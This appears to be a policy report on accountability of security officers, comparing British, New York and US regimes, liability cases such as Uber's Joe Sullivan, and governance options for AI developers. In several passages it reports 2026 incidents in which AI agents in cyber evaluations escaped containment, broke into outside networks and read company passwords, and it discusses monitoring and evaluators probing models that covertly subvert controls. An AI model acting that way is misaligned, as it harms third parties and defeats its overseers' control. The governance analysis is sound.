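When something goes wrong, the regulators ask whether the senior manager took reasonable steps to prevent it, and they can take enforcement action against the manager personally. A firm must also tell the regulators if it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules, and it must pass on six years of conduct information when that person applies for a senior post elsewhere.

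| Regime | Main document | Who signs or holds it | Who receives it | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York financial rule | Annual certification or acknowledgment | Highest-ranking executive and CISO | Department of Financial Services | Penalties |
| Safeguards Rule | Annual written report | Qualified Individual | The board | A case brought by the FTC |
| Defence-contractor rule | Annual certification of a self-inspection | Senior management official | Responsible government agency | Loss of eligibility for classified work |
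| British regime | Statement of responsibilities | Each senior manager | Prudential Regulation Authority and FCA | Enforcement against the firm or the manager |

### What the British evaluation measured

The Prudential Regulation Authority gathered evidence in 2019 and 2020 on whether the regime had made individuals take more responsibility and made it easier to hold them to account. It studied regulatory data, interviewed practitioners and surveyed its own supervisors. It also sent a voluntary questionnaire to a cross-section of 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part of the questionnaire was for the senior manager in charge of the regime at each firm, and the other was for the unit that administered it.

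Among the senior managers, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better, as did 96% of the administering units. Handovers between senior staff improved at 94% of firms. About 70% of the authority's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

A regulated firm has obvious reasons to tell its regulator that the regulator's policy works, which is why the authority advised caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objected that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms concerned. The sample's size matters less than the fact that the regulator was asking, because 120 replies from a well-chosen sample can be informative if people answer frankly. Respondents also ran the regime inside their firms, so they were partly judging their own work.

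The authority also cited an independent survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, which asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The increase is encouraging, but the group of employees surveyed grew during those years and the board had no comparison group outside the regime.

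Records of discipline are harder to interpret. In about four and a half years, firms notified the authority of 16 conduct cases involving senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts under the regime. The low number could reflect good behaviour or firms' reluctance to discipline or report their leaders. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the authority could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent.

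Half of the firms reported that the regime had increased risk aversion. This may only mean that managers had stopped taking bad risks, but some firms blamed unclear expectations about what they had to document. A manager who fears the "reasonable steps" test may spend time compiling records to defend themselves, much as Tetlock's work on accountability would predict. There was less sign of managers passing decisions upwards to protect themselves, since 93% of firms thought that they made decisions at the right level.

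The evaluation did not measure security breaches, so none of this shows whether the regime reduced them. Its best evidence is that firms came to know more precisely who was accountable for what.

### The reforms of 2026

Later reviews have focused on reducing the regime's administrative burden. The government began one in December 2022, and by 2026 it was aiming to halve that burden. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) reports that respondents had a "widespread appetite to streamline the regime" without weakening its benefits.

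Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a legal assessment from May 2026, finds that Britain's senior managers regime has defined senior people's responsibilities well but has not provided the clearer route to enforcement that its founders wanted. Regulators had brought no cases under the Duty of Responsibility, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps in their own areas. If British banks did become clearer about who answers for what, they apparently did so without many senior managers being punished under the duty, though the possibility of punishment may still have mattered.

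Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to notify regulators of changes to statements of responsibilities, as the National Law Review's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability* (2026) explains. This may be a sensible saving at a bank, but at an AI developer it could make the statement useless when someone needs it. OpenAI took until August to publicly identify its new head of safety, and a six-month allowance would have let it wait much longer.

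The regulators proposed larger changes in October. They would abolish certification for staff below the top level and let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of seeking approval. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) puts the expected savings at about £2 billion over ten years, with around 43% fewer applications for the Prudential Regulation Authority to approve. Chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs would still need approval. The regulators recognise that a lighter burden may bring more risk, according to the National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). They would still hold senior managers individually accountable, which suggests that they consider this the part of the regime most worth its burden.

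### Executives and breach rates

Researchers have tried to measure effects on security more directly by comparing breaches at companies with different kinds of leadership. *The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found that companies with a technology executive on the top management team were less likely to have a breach. *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2021) linked IT expertise among top executives to fewer reported breaches, and argued that one executive cannot reduce the risk alone.

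*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs et al., 2016) seems to show the opposite. Companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a breach, particularly if the committee was new. The association weakened as committees became established.

These are associations, and they mostly concern technology executives and directors, not security officers with written duties. Two problems make it hard to draw conclusions even about the people they cover.

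One problem is that reported breaches can rise while actual breaches fall, because a good officer finds breaches that the company used to miss. Suppose a group of companies suffers 40 breaches a year and detects and reports a quarter of them, so the public record contains 10. Each company then appoints a capable officer. Actual breaches fall by 40%, to 24, but the companies now detect and report three quarters of them, so the number on the public record rises by 80%, to 18.

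Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Someone counting only its notices to more than 100 organisations would conclude that its security got much worse just when it began to look properly for security problems.

The other problem is selection, because companies at higher risk have more reason to appoint an officer, and many do so after a breach. In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are high-risk, with a 20% chance of a breach in a given year, and 100 are low-risk, with a 5% chance. An officer halves a company's risk, and 80 of the high-risk companies and 20 of the low-risk ones appoint one. On average, 8.5 of the 100 companies with officers would have a breach that year, compared with 8 of the 100 without, even though the officers halved the risk.

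| Group | High-risk companies | Low-risk companies | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an officer | 80, at 10% each | 20, at 2.5% each | 8.5 |
| Without an officer | 20, at 20% each | 80, at 5% each | 8 |

The companies with officers have slightly more breaches, even though every officer halves the risk and every breach in this example is reported. A researcher who didn't know which companies were high-risk might conclude that officers achieve nothing.

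Selection can also make officers look more effective than they are. A company that appoints one after an unlucky year would probably have fewer breaches the next year anyway. One that promotes its technology chief to the top team may also be spending more on security, and the spending could be what reduces breaches. So neither the favourable results nor the result on committees shows whether appointing someone prevents breaches. The pattern Higgs and colleagues found is at least what one would expect if companies set up committees when they are in trouble, or if new committees uncover old problems.

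New York's exemptions could allow a better comparison. A company above the rule's revenue and asset thresholds must appoint a CISO only if it has at least 20 employees and contractors. Companies on both sides of that line must report incidents to the department within 72 hours. A researcher could compare companies just above and just below it, which should otherwise be much alike. But the smaller companies are also exempt from duties such as security testing and incident planning, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of these requirements, not the effect of the CISO alone. It would also be weak evidence about a company the size of Google.

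### Which AI developers face something similar

Banks and defence contractors need permission to operate, and a supervisor can withdraw it. An American AI developer does not need a licence to train a model, so it has no equivalent permission to lose. The closest sanction is the European Commission's power to order the recall of a general-purpose model, which applies only in the EU market.

Some developers are subject to the older rules through other parts of their business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have contracts to provide the Defense Department with cloud services that include classified work. A business that holds classified information needs a facility clearance, and must therefore have the three named officials. But the clearance belongs to a particular legal entity and the officials' duties concern classified information, so Google's security officer for government work may have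 no authority over an evaluation at Google DeepMind.

It is less clear whether the specialist AI companies hold facility clearances. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract does not by itself show that a developer holds a clearance, because its model can run on classified systems that another company operates.

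Financial rules reach developers mostly through their customers. New York requires banks and insurers to set minimum security standards for suppliers that handle their confidential information. The banks' and insurers' policies must also address, where relevant, whether a supplier must notify them of an incident affecting that information. A developer that processes a New York bank's documents may therefore have to promise the bank prompt notice, but that promise would not protect a third party whose network the developer's AI agent enters.

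The FTC's 2021 revision extended the Safeguards Rule to "finders", companies that bring buyers and sellers together. A developer whose chatbot helps people shop might need legal advice on whether it is a finder. Even if it is, the Qualified Individual's duties would cover customer information, not cyber evaluations.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such regimes depend on capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and means of enforcement, and work less well when any of these is weak. A developer that voluntarily names a security officer has supplied some of the leadership and perhaps some requirements, but it still checks and enforces its own compliance.

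One of the schemes Mitch and colleagues outline would authorise developers to sell AI to federal agencies if they met security standards and passed outside assessments. The government could suspend or revoke the authorisation. This would give the officer's signature some of the force it has at a defence contractor, though only at companies that wanted federal business. They warn that very strict standards could discourage developers from taking part. A law covering every high-risk developer would avoid that problem and could allow regulators to suspend operations, but it would cost the industry more.

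### What a developer could copy now

Developers could adopt several features of these regimes without a new law. A developer could draw a British-style map of its senior managers' responsibilities and look for incidents that aren't clearly assigned to anyone. One of the first to check is an AI agent's break-in during a cyber evaluation, which the CISO and the head of safety could each leave to the other. The company can then assign responsibility before an engineer has to work out whom to call. It should update the map on the same day that an officer is replaced.

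The chief executive and the security officer could also both sign an annual statement to the board, which could admit failure, as New York allows. Written definitions would need to include harm to outsiders, because copying the financial rules verbatim would leave out the incidents that made AI developers' security a public issue in 2026. For the same reason, the officer's report should cover what the company's agents did on other people's networks as well as what intruders did on the company's network.

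Government inspection of defence contractors is harder for AI developers to copy. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and a contractor cannot drop them without giving up its classified work. An AI developer's board can ask to see logs, and an outside auditor can interview staff, but either may depend on the company for access or fees.

New York may be best placed to close this gap, because the office that will administer its AI law is part of the Department of Financial Services. The department already receives yearly security filings signed by both a chief executive and a CISO. From January 2027 it will also oversee large AI developers, but the amended RAISE Act requires them only to name people the government can contact.

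## Personal liability of security officers

New York's AI law penalizes the developer, not the people the developer names as contacts. In other industries, prosecutors and regulators have also pursued individual security and technology executives. How the threat of personal liability changes an officer's behaviour depends on whether the law punishes lying about an incident, failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, or simply being in charge when it happened.

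### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer in 2015. The FTC was already investigating the company over a 2014 breach, in which a hacker found a login key in publicly posted code and used it to download drivers' data. Sullivan helped Uber respond to the investigation, and in November 2016 he testified under oath.

Ten days later, Sullivan learned that hackers had breached Uber again in much the same way. They took records of about 57 million users and drivers, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, and the hackers signed agreements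 falsely stating that they had taken no data.

Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed, but kept the breach from the company's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data were encrypted, although the breach had shown that some were not. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, dismissed him and made the breach public.

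In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. Both charges were for concealing the hack, so prosecutors would have had no basis for them if he had reported it to the general counsel and the FTC when he learned of it, however poor Uber's defences were.

Prosecutors wanted Joe Sullivan to serve 15 months in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Avoids Prison Time Over Data Breach Cover-Up*. In May 2023, Judge William Orrick instead sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Dark Reading's *Judge Spares Former Uber CISO Jail Time Over 2016 Data Breach Charges* reports that Orrick told Sullivan to tell other CISOs "you got a break".

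A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. Sullivan had argued that he could be guilty of withholding information only if he personally had a duty to disclose it. McKeown (2025) wrote for the court in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* that omitting this from the jury instructions was harmless even if it was a mistake. Uber had a duty to tell the FTC, and a person who wilfully causes a company to break such a duty can be guilty without personally having that duty.

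Sullivan then asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department agreed with him that obstruction requires a link between the conduct and the proceeding, but denied that his case raised the issue, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). The Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

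### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds announced that attackers had compromised Orion, its network monitoring product. Almost three years later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown. The SEC (2023) accused them of fraud and internal control failures, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security practices and known risks since its 2018 stock market listing.

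Brown was vice president of security and architecture during that period, according to the complaint quoted in NYU's *SolarWinds Corporation*. The SEC stated that the conduct would have been illegal even if the attack had never happened, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC SolarWinds Case Mostly Dismissed by SDNY Court* (2024) explains.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims on July 18, 2024. He rejected a novel theory that securities law requires companies to have cybersecurity controls that keep intruders out of their systems. Under that theory, weak security would itself have been an offence. He also dismissed every claim about what SolarWinds told investors after it discovered the attack.

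The surviving claim concerned a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website. The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement* quotes the judge as finding that the SEC had plausibly alleged intent to deceive in Brown's promotion of the statement. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it occurred, would break the law, so he did not find that Brown had deceived anyone.

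No court decided that question. The parties reported a settlement in principle in July 2025, but on November 20 the SEC dropped the case "with prejudice", meaning it cannot bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the commission's discretion and adds that it does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* notes that a new enforcement director personally signed the filing, after the agency had earlier indicated it would go to trial. The dismissal therefore offers only limited reassurance to a CISO who makes a false public statement about security.

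### Carlos Abarca and TSB

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The problems affected 1.9 million customers and took until December to resolve fully.

SABIS, an IT supplier owned by TSB's Spanish parent company, had built the system. Abarca had run the supplier's Spanish company before he joined the bank. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to confirm that it was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes SABIS's assurances as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation", and some tests were unfinished. Abarca told TSB's board, in one paragraph, that he was satisfied with the confirmation. He didn't attach the letter or check whether SABIS had questioned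 its subcontractors' assurances. He also didn't ensure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS after earlier, smaller launches went badly.

The regulator concluded that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. It set his fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. Abarca had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, but this did not excuse him from checking the project the second time.

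TSB itself paid £48.65 million to two regulators, according to Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023). Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the findings against him. The regulator fined him under a conduct rule for senior managers, which is separate from Britain's Duty of Responsibility. No case has been brought under that duty.

### Lies, omissions and outcomes

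None of these three men faced punishment merely because something went wrong. American food and drug law comes closer to allowing such punishment. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, over a rat-infested warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had meant to break the law, only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem. He paid a $250 fine. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation still has a defence under this rule.

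| Ground for liability | Case | What the authority had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Sullivan | Intent to obstruct a proceeding he knew about; concealing a felony he knew about | Three years' probation and a $50,000 fine |
| A misleading public statement | Brown | A materially false statement and intent to deceive | Never decided; the SEC dropped the case |
| Failure to take reasonable steps | Abarca | Conduct outside the range of reasonable responses | £81,620 |
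| The outcome, given authority over it | Park | Authority to prevent or correct the violation | $250 |

Outcomes still affect who is punished. The Prudential Regulation Authority investigated Abarca because the move failed, and it considered how many customers were affected when it set his fine. A technology chief who relied on a similar letter before a move that happened to go well would probably not have been investigated.

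Making officers liable for outcomes can also discourage them from reporting breaches. Suppose an officer faces a penalty *F* for any breach and a further penalty *G* for hiding one, and the chance that somebody discovers a hidden breach is *q*. The expected penalty is *F* for reporting a breach and *q*(*F* + *G*) for hiding it. An officer who considers only these penalties therefore reports if *G* is greater than *F*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

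If the penalty for a breach is $100,000 and a hidden breach has a 30% chance of being discovered, the additional penalty for hiding it must exceed about $233,000 to deter concealment. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the additional penalty must exceed $1.9 million. Without a penalty for the breach itself, any penalty for concealment is enough. This matters for AI developers because the victim may never find out about a breach unless the developer reports it, as OpenAI's Jason Kwon conceded about the Medicare portal.

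### The case for personal liability

Supporters of personal liability argue that it gives officers a reason to push back against their employers. An officer who could be fined for approving an evaluation has a personal stake in asking for enough staff to check it, and can refuse to sign without seeming disloyal. If the chief executive won't pay for the staff, the officer has good reason to put the request and its refusal in writing, and the chief executive then knows there will be a record of who made the decision.

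Abarca's case supports part of this argument. A technology chief who has read the notice would ask a supplier for test results, attach them to the recommendation and tell the board which tests were unfinished. The board would then have better information, whatever the officer's motive.

Telling Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, did not protect Sullivan, and prosecutors never charged Kalanick. A security officer therefore has a reason to tell the general counsel even when the chief executive already knows.

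A written warning does not make anyone act on it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had put their concerns in writing, to little effect. Personal liability would have given a security officer a stronger reason to pursue such a warning, but the executives' incentives would have changed only if they were liable too.

### Candidates, paperwork and blame

Good candidates may refuse a job that carries a risk of prosecution. The Sullivan case was probably the first criminal case against a security executive for mishandling a breach, and it divided the profession, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023). In the SolarWinds case, a group filing as Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations (2024) asked the court to accept a brief supporting dismissal.

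These reactions show that security officers were worried, but they don't show that many turned jobs down. Higher pay can make up for a fine like Abarca's, which was about a tenth of one year's income, but hardly for a criminal conviction. Some refusals could be useful, because a candidate who declines a post that has no stop authority or budget gives the board information that an eager candidate would not.

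Survey evidence supports the objection about paperwork, though it comes from finance rather than from AI developers. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own survey of 120 banks and insurers, half said that the British regime had increased risk aversion. But the replies covered managers of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how security officers behave.

Liability can also make officers write too little. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses, because their honest internal assessments could be used against them. Keeping records helps an officer under a reasonable-steps rule, but in a fraud case those records can be used to show that the officer knew a public statement was false. The officer can remove that danger by correcting the statement,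 but only if the company allows it, and marketing and legal staff often control what appears on the website.

The fear that executives will shift the blame is harder to answer. According to JD Supra's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds*, the company's chief financial officer also received a notice that the SEC intended to bring charges, but the agency sued only Brown and the company. If the security chief is the only person a regulator pursues, colleagues with more power over budgets and public statements may feel safer. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone. Sullivan fits that description poorly, because he had considerable control over the cover-up and lied to the executive who asked him about it.

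### Indemnity, insurance and a shared duty

An indemnity is a company's promise to pay an officer's legal costs and, in some cases, settlements or fines. It matters most to officers who have done nothing wrong. Brown was a defendant for two years, and no court found that he had broken the law. In exchange for the dismissal, he and SolarWinds agreed not to seek their legal fees from the government. Many more people are investigated than fined. In April 2022 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

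Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets a company indemnify an officer who acted in good faith. It requires the company to repay the costs of a successful defence only for directors and certain officers, such as the chief executive and chief financial officer. A chief information security officer is not automatically on that list, so they need a contract that promises indemnification and payment of legal fees as the case proceeds.

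Directors' and officers' insurance can pay when the company cannot or will not. The policy should name the security officer's post, since an insurer may otherwise argue that the holder is an ordinary employee. Such policies commonly exclude fraud once a court has established it. This exclusion seems right, because insurance that paid for everything would remove the reason to be careful, while insurance for defence costs protects honest officers from ruin without shielding dishonest ones from liability.

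Placing a duty on the chief executive too is a more direct way to keep the security officer from taking all the blame. New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies requires both of them to sign the annual filing on whether the company complied. A chief executive who refuses the officer's request for monitoring staff and then has to sign that filing shares the consequences of the refusal.

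The law could also exempt an officer from any personal penalty for the breach itself if the officer tells the victim and the regulator within a set time, which would reduce *F* to zero in the example above. The exemption should not cover lies or reckless conduct before the breach, or an officer could ignore every warning and still avoid a penalty by reporting quickly.

### Individuals and the incidents of 2026

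As of December 2026, no regulator, prosecutor or court is known to have sanctioned an individual over that year's AI incidents. California's November lawsuit was against OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn over alleged mishandling of information, not over a break-in.

Official inquiries, including letters from members of Congress, have mostly concerned the companies' conduct. The questions reported from the Australian hearing were about OpenAI's delay and its choice of whom to tell. To establish individual responsibility, an inquiry would have to ask who decided on June 27 that the evaluation could continue, who approved the restart on July 7, and what each of them knew.

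American law offers few ways to punish security officers for a bad decision made in good faith. The AI laws in California and New York do not impose a duty to take reasonable steps on a named executive, so conduct like Abarca's would lead at most to a penalty for the company. The closest parallel to his case at AI developers is their existing use of contractors to run cyber evaluations. An officer who accepts a contractor's word that a test network is closed, without asking whether anyone has tried to get out of it, relies on the same kind of assurance as Abarca did.

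An officer who knowingly hides an AI agent's break-in from a federal agency investigating the company could face an obstruction charge, as Uber's former security chief Joe Sullivan did. A charge of misprision, or concealing a felony, is less likely because prosecutors must prove that somebody committed the underlying felony. Human hackers intentionally broke into Uber's systems, but if an AI agent breaks in without any employee intending it to, there may be no felony to conceal.

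On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement with the hackers had turned their intrusion into authorised research, but the court held that the company could not authorise it after the fact. A developer probably could not make a break-in authorised by persuading the victim to call it a "security test" afterwards either, though no court has considered such a case.

### Once a developer's shares are on the market

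SEC rules adopted in 2023 require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The attorney general can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

The rules define an incident as an unauthorised event "on or conducted through" the company's systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. OpenAI's July incident would qualify, because the agents took control of some of OpenAI's machines and read its passwords. The Medicare break-in probably would not, because the information at risk belonged to somebody else. Although it mattered to the Australian government, it might also be too small to matter to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If investors sue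 or a regulator intervenes, the company may have to disclose the break-in elsewhere in its filings.

A listed company's annual report must describe which managers or committees are responsible for cybersecurity risk, what expertise they have, and whether they report on it to the board. If OpenAI and Anthropic were listed, they would have to disclose information about their CISOs that their safety frameworks omit. However, a listed company need not have a CISO, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the report rather than the security officer.

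Fraud law applies to private share sales as well as public ones, but a listing greatly increases the number of investors who could claim that a statement misled them. Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025) advises that timely and accurate disclosure remains paramount, even though the SEC may have become less aggressive. AI developers publish far more about their safeguards than most software companies. If a listed developer's website promised that agents in evaluations could not reach the internet, and the security officer promoted that promise while knowing that agents had repeatedly reached it, the claim against the officer would closely resemble the one that survived against Brown.

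## One officer, several owners or a committee

A board or court must establish that a decision was the security officer's to make before it can hold the officer accountable for it. A developer can assign all security decisions to one person, divide them among several owners, or give them to a committee. It can also have auditors or outside evaluators check whoever decides. Most companies will combine these arrangements.

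### A single accountable officer

A single officer can connect warnings that reach the company separately. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have done this with the sightings of May and June 2026. A single officer also knows that the decision is hers, so she cannot leave it to a colleague.

A single officer tends to fail through overload. Suppose a developer runs 40 evaluations a week and a careful review of each takes two hours. An officer who must approve them all needs 80 hours a week for that alone, so she either delays the research or starts approving evaluations she hasn't reviewed. Colleagues are also less likely to catch her mistakes, because the company has told them the decision is hers.

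### Separate owners for each activity

Standard security practice is to divide duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends splitting tasks so that no one person or team can broadly affect a whole system alone, and requiring two or more administrators to cooperate on critical operations. Dividing duties protects a company from careless and dishonest insiders and lets each owner get to know one area well.

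The two-person rule works badly for stopping a run, though. If two people must agree before a run ends, it will continue when either of them misses a phone call. A developer could sensibly require two people to approve starting or restarting a risky run but let either one stop it.

Separate ownership usually fails because nobody sees the whole incident. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, makes this argument about the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluation teams, infrastructure teams, corporate security, outside platforms and outside assessors each held part of the picture, and they made local decisions without a shared account of what was happening. Raftari's remedy keeps separate owners but names them for every evaluation:

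- a programme owner at the developer, who is accountable for the evaluation
- an environment owner at the organisation that runs the test
- a security lead, who confirms that the test is contained and holds stop authority
- an incident lead, who coordinates notices to outsiders, the preservation of evidence and repairs

A small team may give several of these roles to one person, but it must write down the duties and the escalation path. Raftari also wants a named incident commander and the authority to pause related runs across teams. That authority would have been useful at OpenAI, where agents from separate runs were sharing what they had learned.

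Raftari predicts that central command and stop conditions fixed in advance will together shorten the median time from detecting an incident to containing it, compared with matched exercises in which staff escalate at their own discretion. The prediction is plausible, but because it combines two changes, an exercise that confirmed it wouldn't show whether the commander or the fixed conditions had saved the time. The distinction matters to the company because fixing conditions in advance costs less than hiring a new executive.

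Nobody has tested the proposal, and Raftari describes the framework as conceptual. It appears in a single-author preprint based on public records, many of them written by the companies involved.

The four roles also don't settle who makes the important decision to restart after an incident. Raftari says "the responsible team" approves a restart once it has tested the correction, but doesn't specify which of the four people that means. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the company's July 7 restart.

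### A committee of executives or directors

A committee can combine kinds of knowledge that no single officer has, and a chief executive will find it harder to pressure or dismiss a group than one employee. These advantages matter most for decisions that can wait a few days, such as whether to release a model. OpenAI has a board committee that can delay a release.

Committees are bad at emergencies. Suppose a committee of five needs three members to act, and each has a 30% chance of answering within 15 minutes on a Sunday morning. The committee could then act in time only about once in six emergencies. Even with more time, each member may assume that someone else has read the papers properly, and a collective decision makes it hard to question anyone afterwards. Recording how each member voted, and why, would make them easier to question but wouldn't make the committee faster.

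One of OpenAI's new agreements with outside evaluators should make the company's directors less dependent on what managers tell them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the research group will give its complete, unredacted findings to the directors' Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee with disputes over access.

### Internal audit

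Auditors check whether the company follows its own rules and whether the people making security decisions have the right information, but they don't make those decisions themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer could organise this work, drawing on audit practice in other industries.

A chief audit executive would run the internal audit department and report directly to the board. This person would propose an audit plan, usually for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. To stay independent, the auditors would work outside the product and safety teams, and their pay wouldn't depend on releasing models. Former safety team members would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had helped design. The EU's code of practice suggests giving its assurance duty to a head of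 internal audit, and Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper partly to show how a developer could fulfil that duty.

Internal auditors could find gaps in responsibility between owners before an incident exposes them. Gomez and colleagues describe one kind of audit that examines decision rights and escalation, mostly through interviews and documents. It is the cheapest kind and interferes least with research, but they warn that a company can pass an audit of governance alone even if its defences don't work. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 breach, yet left known software flaws unrepaired. An auditor at an AI developer should therefore ask who has the authority to stop an evaluation, and also observe that person stopping one.

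The company must also decide how much to show its auditors. An outside audit firm may seem more independent, but giving it details of unreleased models creates another way for those details to leak. Employees can work inside the company's secure systems, though outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive on the staff brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with the internal auditors, or even with the chief audit executive alone, while the specialists work from checklists and answers that the internal team has validated.

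That compromise limits what the specialists can confirm. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly. METR might have been unable to tell if a response was wrong.

Audits are also slow. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, and even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues recommend for emerging problems take six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had ordered one on May 26, it would have finished between July 7 and July 21, possibly after the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11.

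Many specialists think developers need more auditing. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among security priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and was the contractor in the Anthropic and Google incidents.

### Embedded outside evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer but for another organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the strongest argument for this arrangement. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release, which was too late to catch the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in the arrangement, since it does this kind of work, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

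On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

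Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on similar risks, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may publicly state whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less access and independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, carries out limited reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

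OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | Three excluded categories of information; redactions in predefined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert controls; six people for four months | Conversations mainly with pre-approved staff; cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or other evidence establishes it |
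| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

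Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

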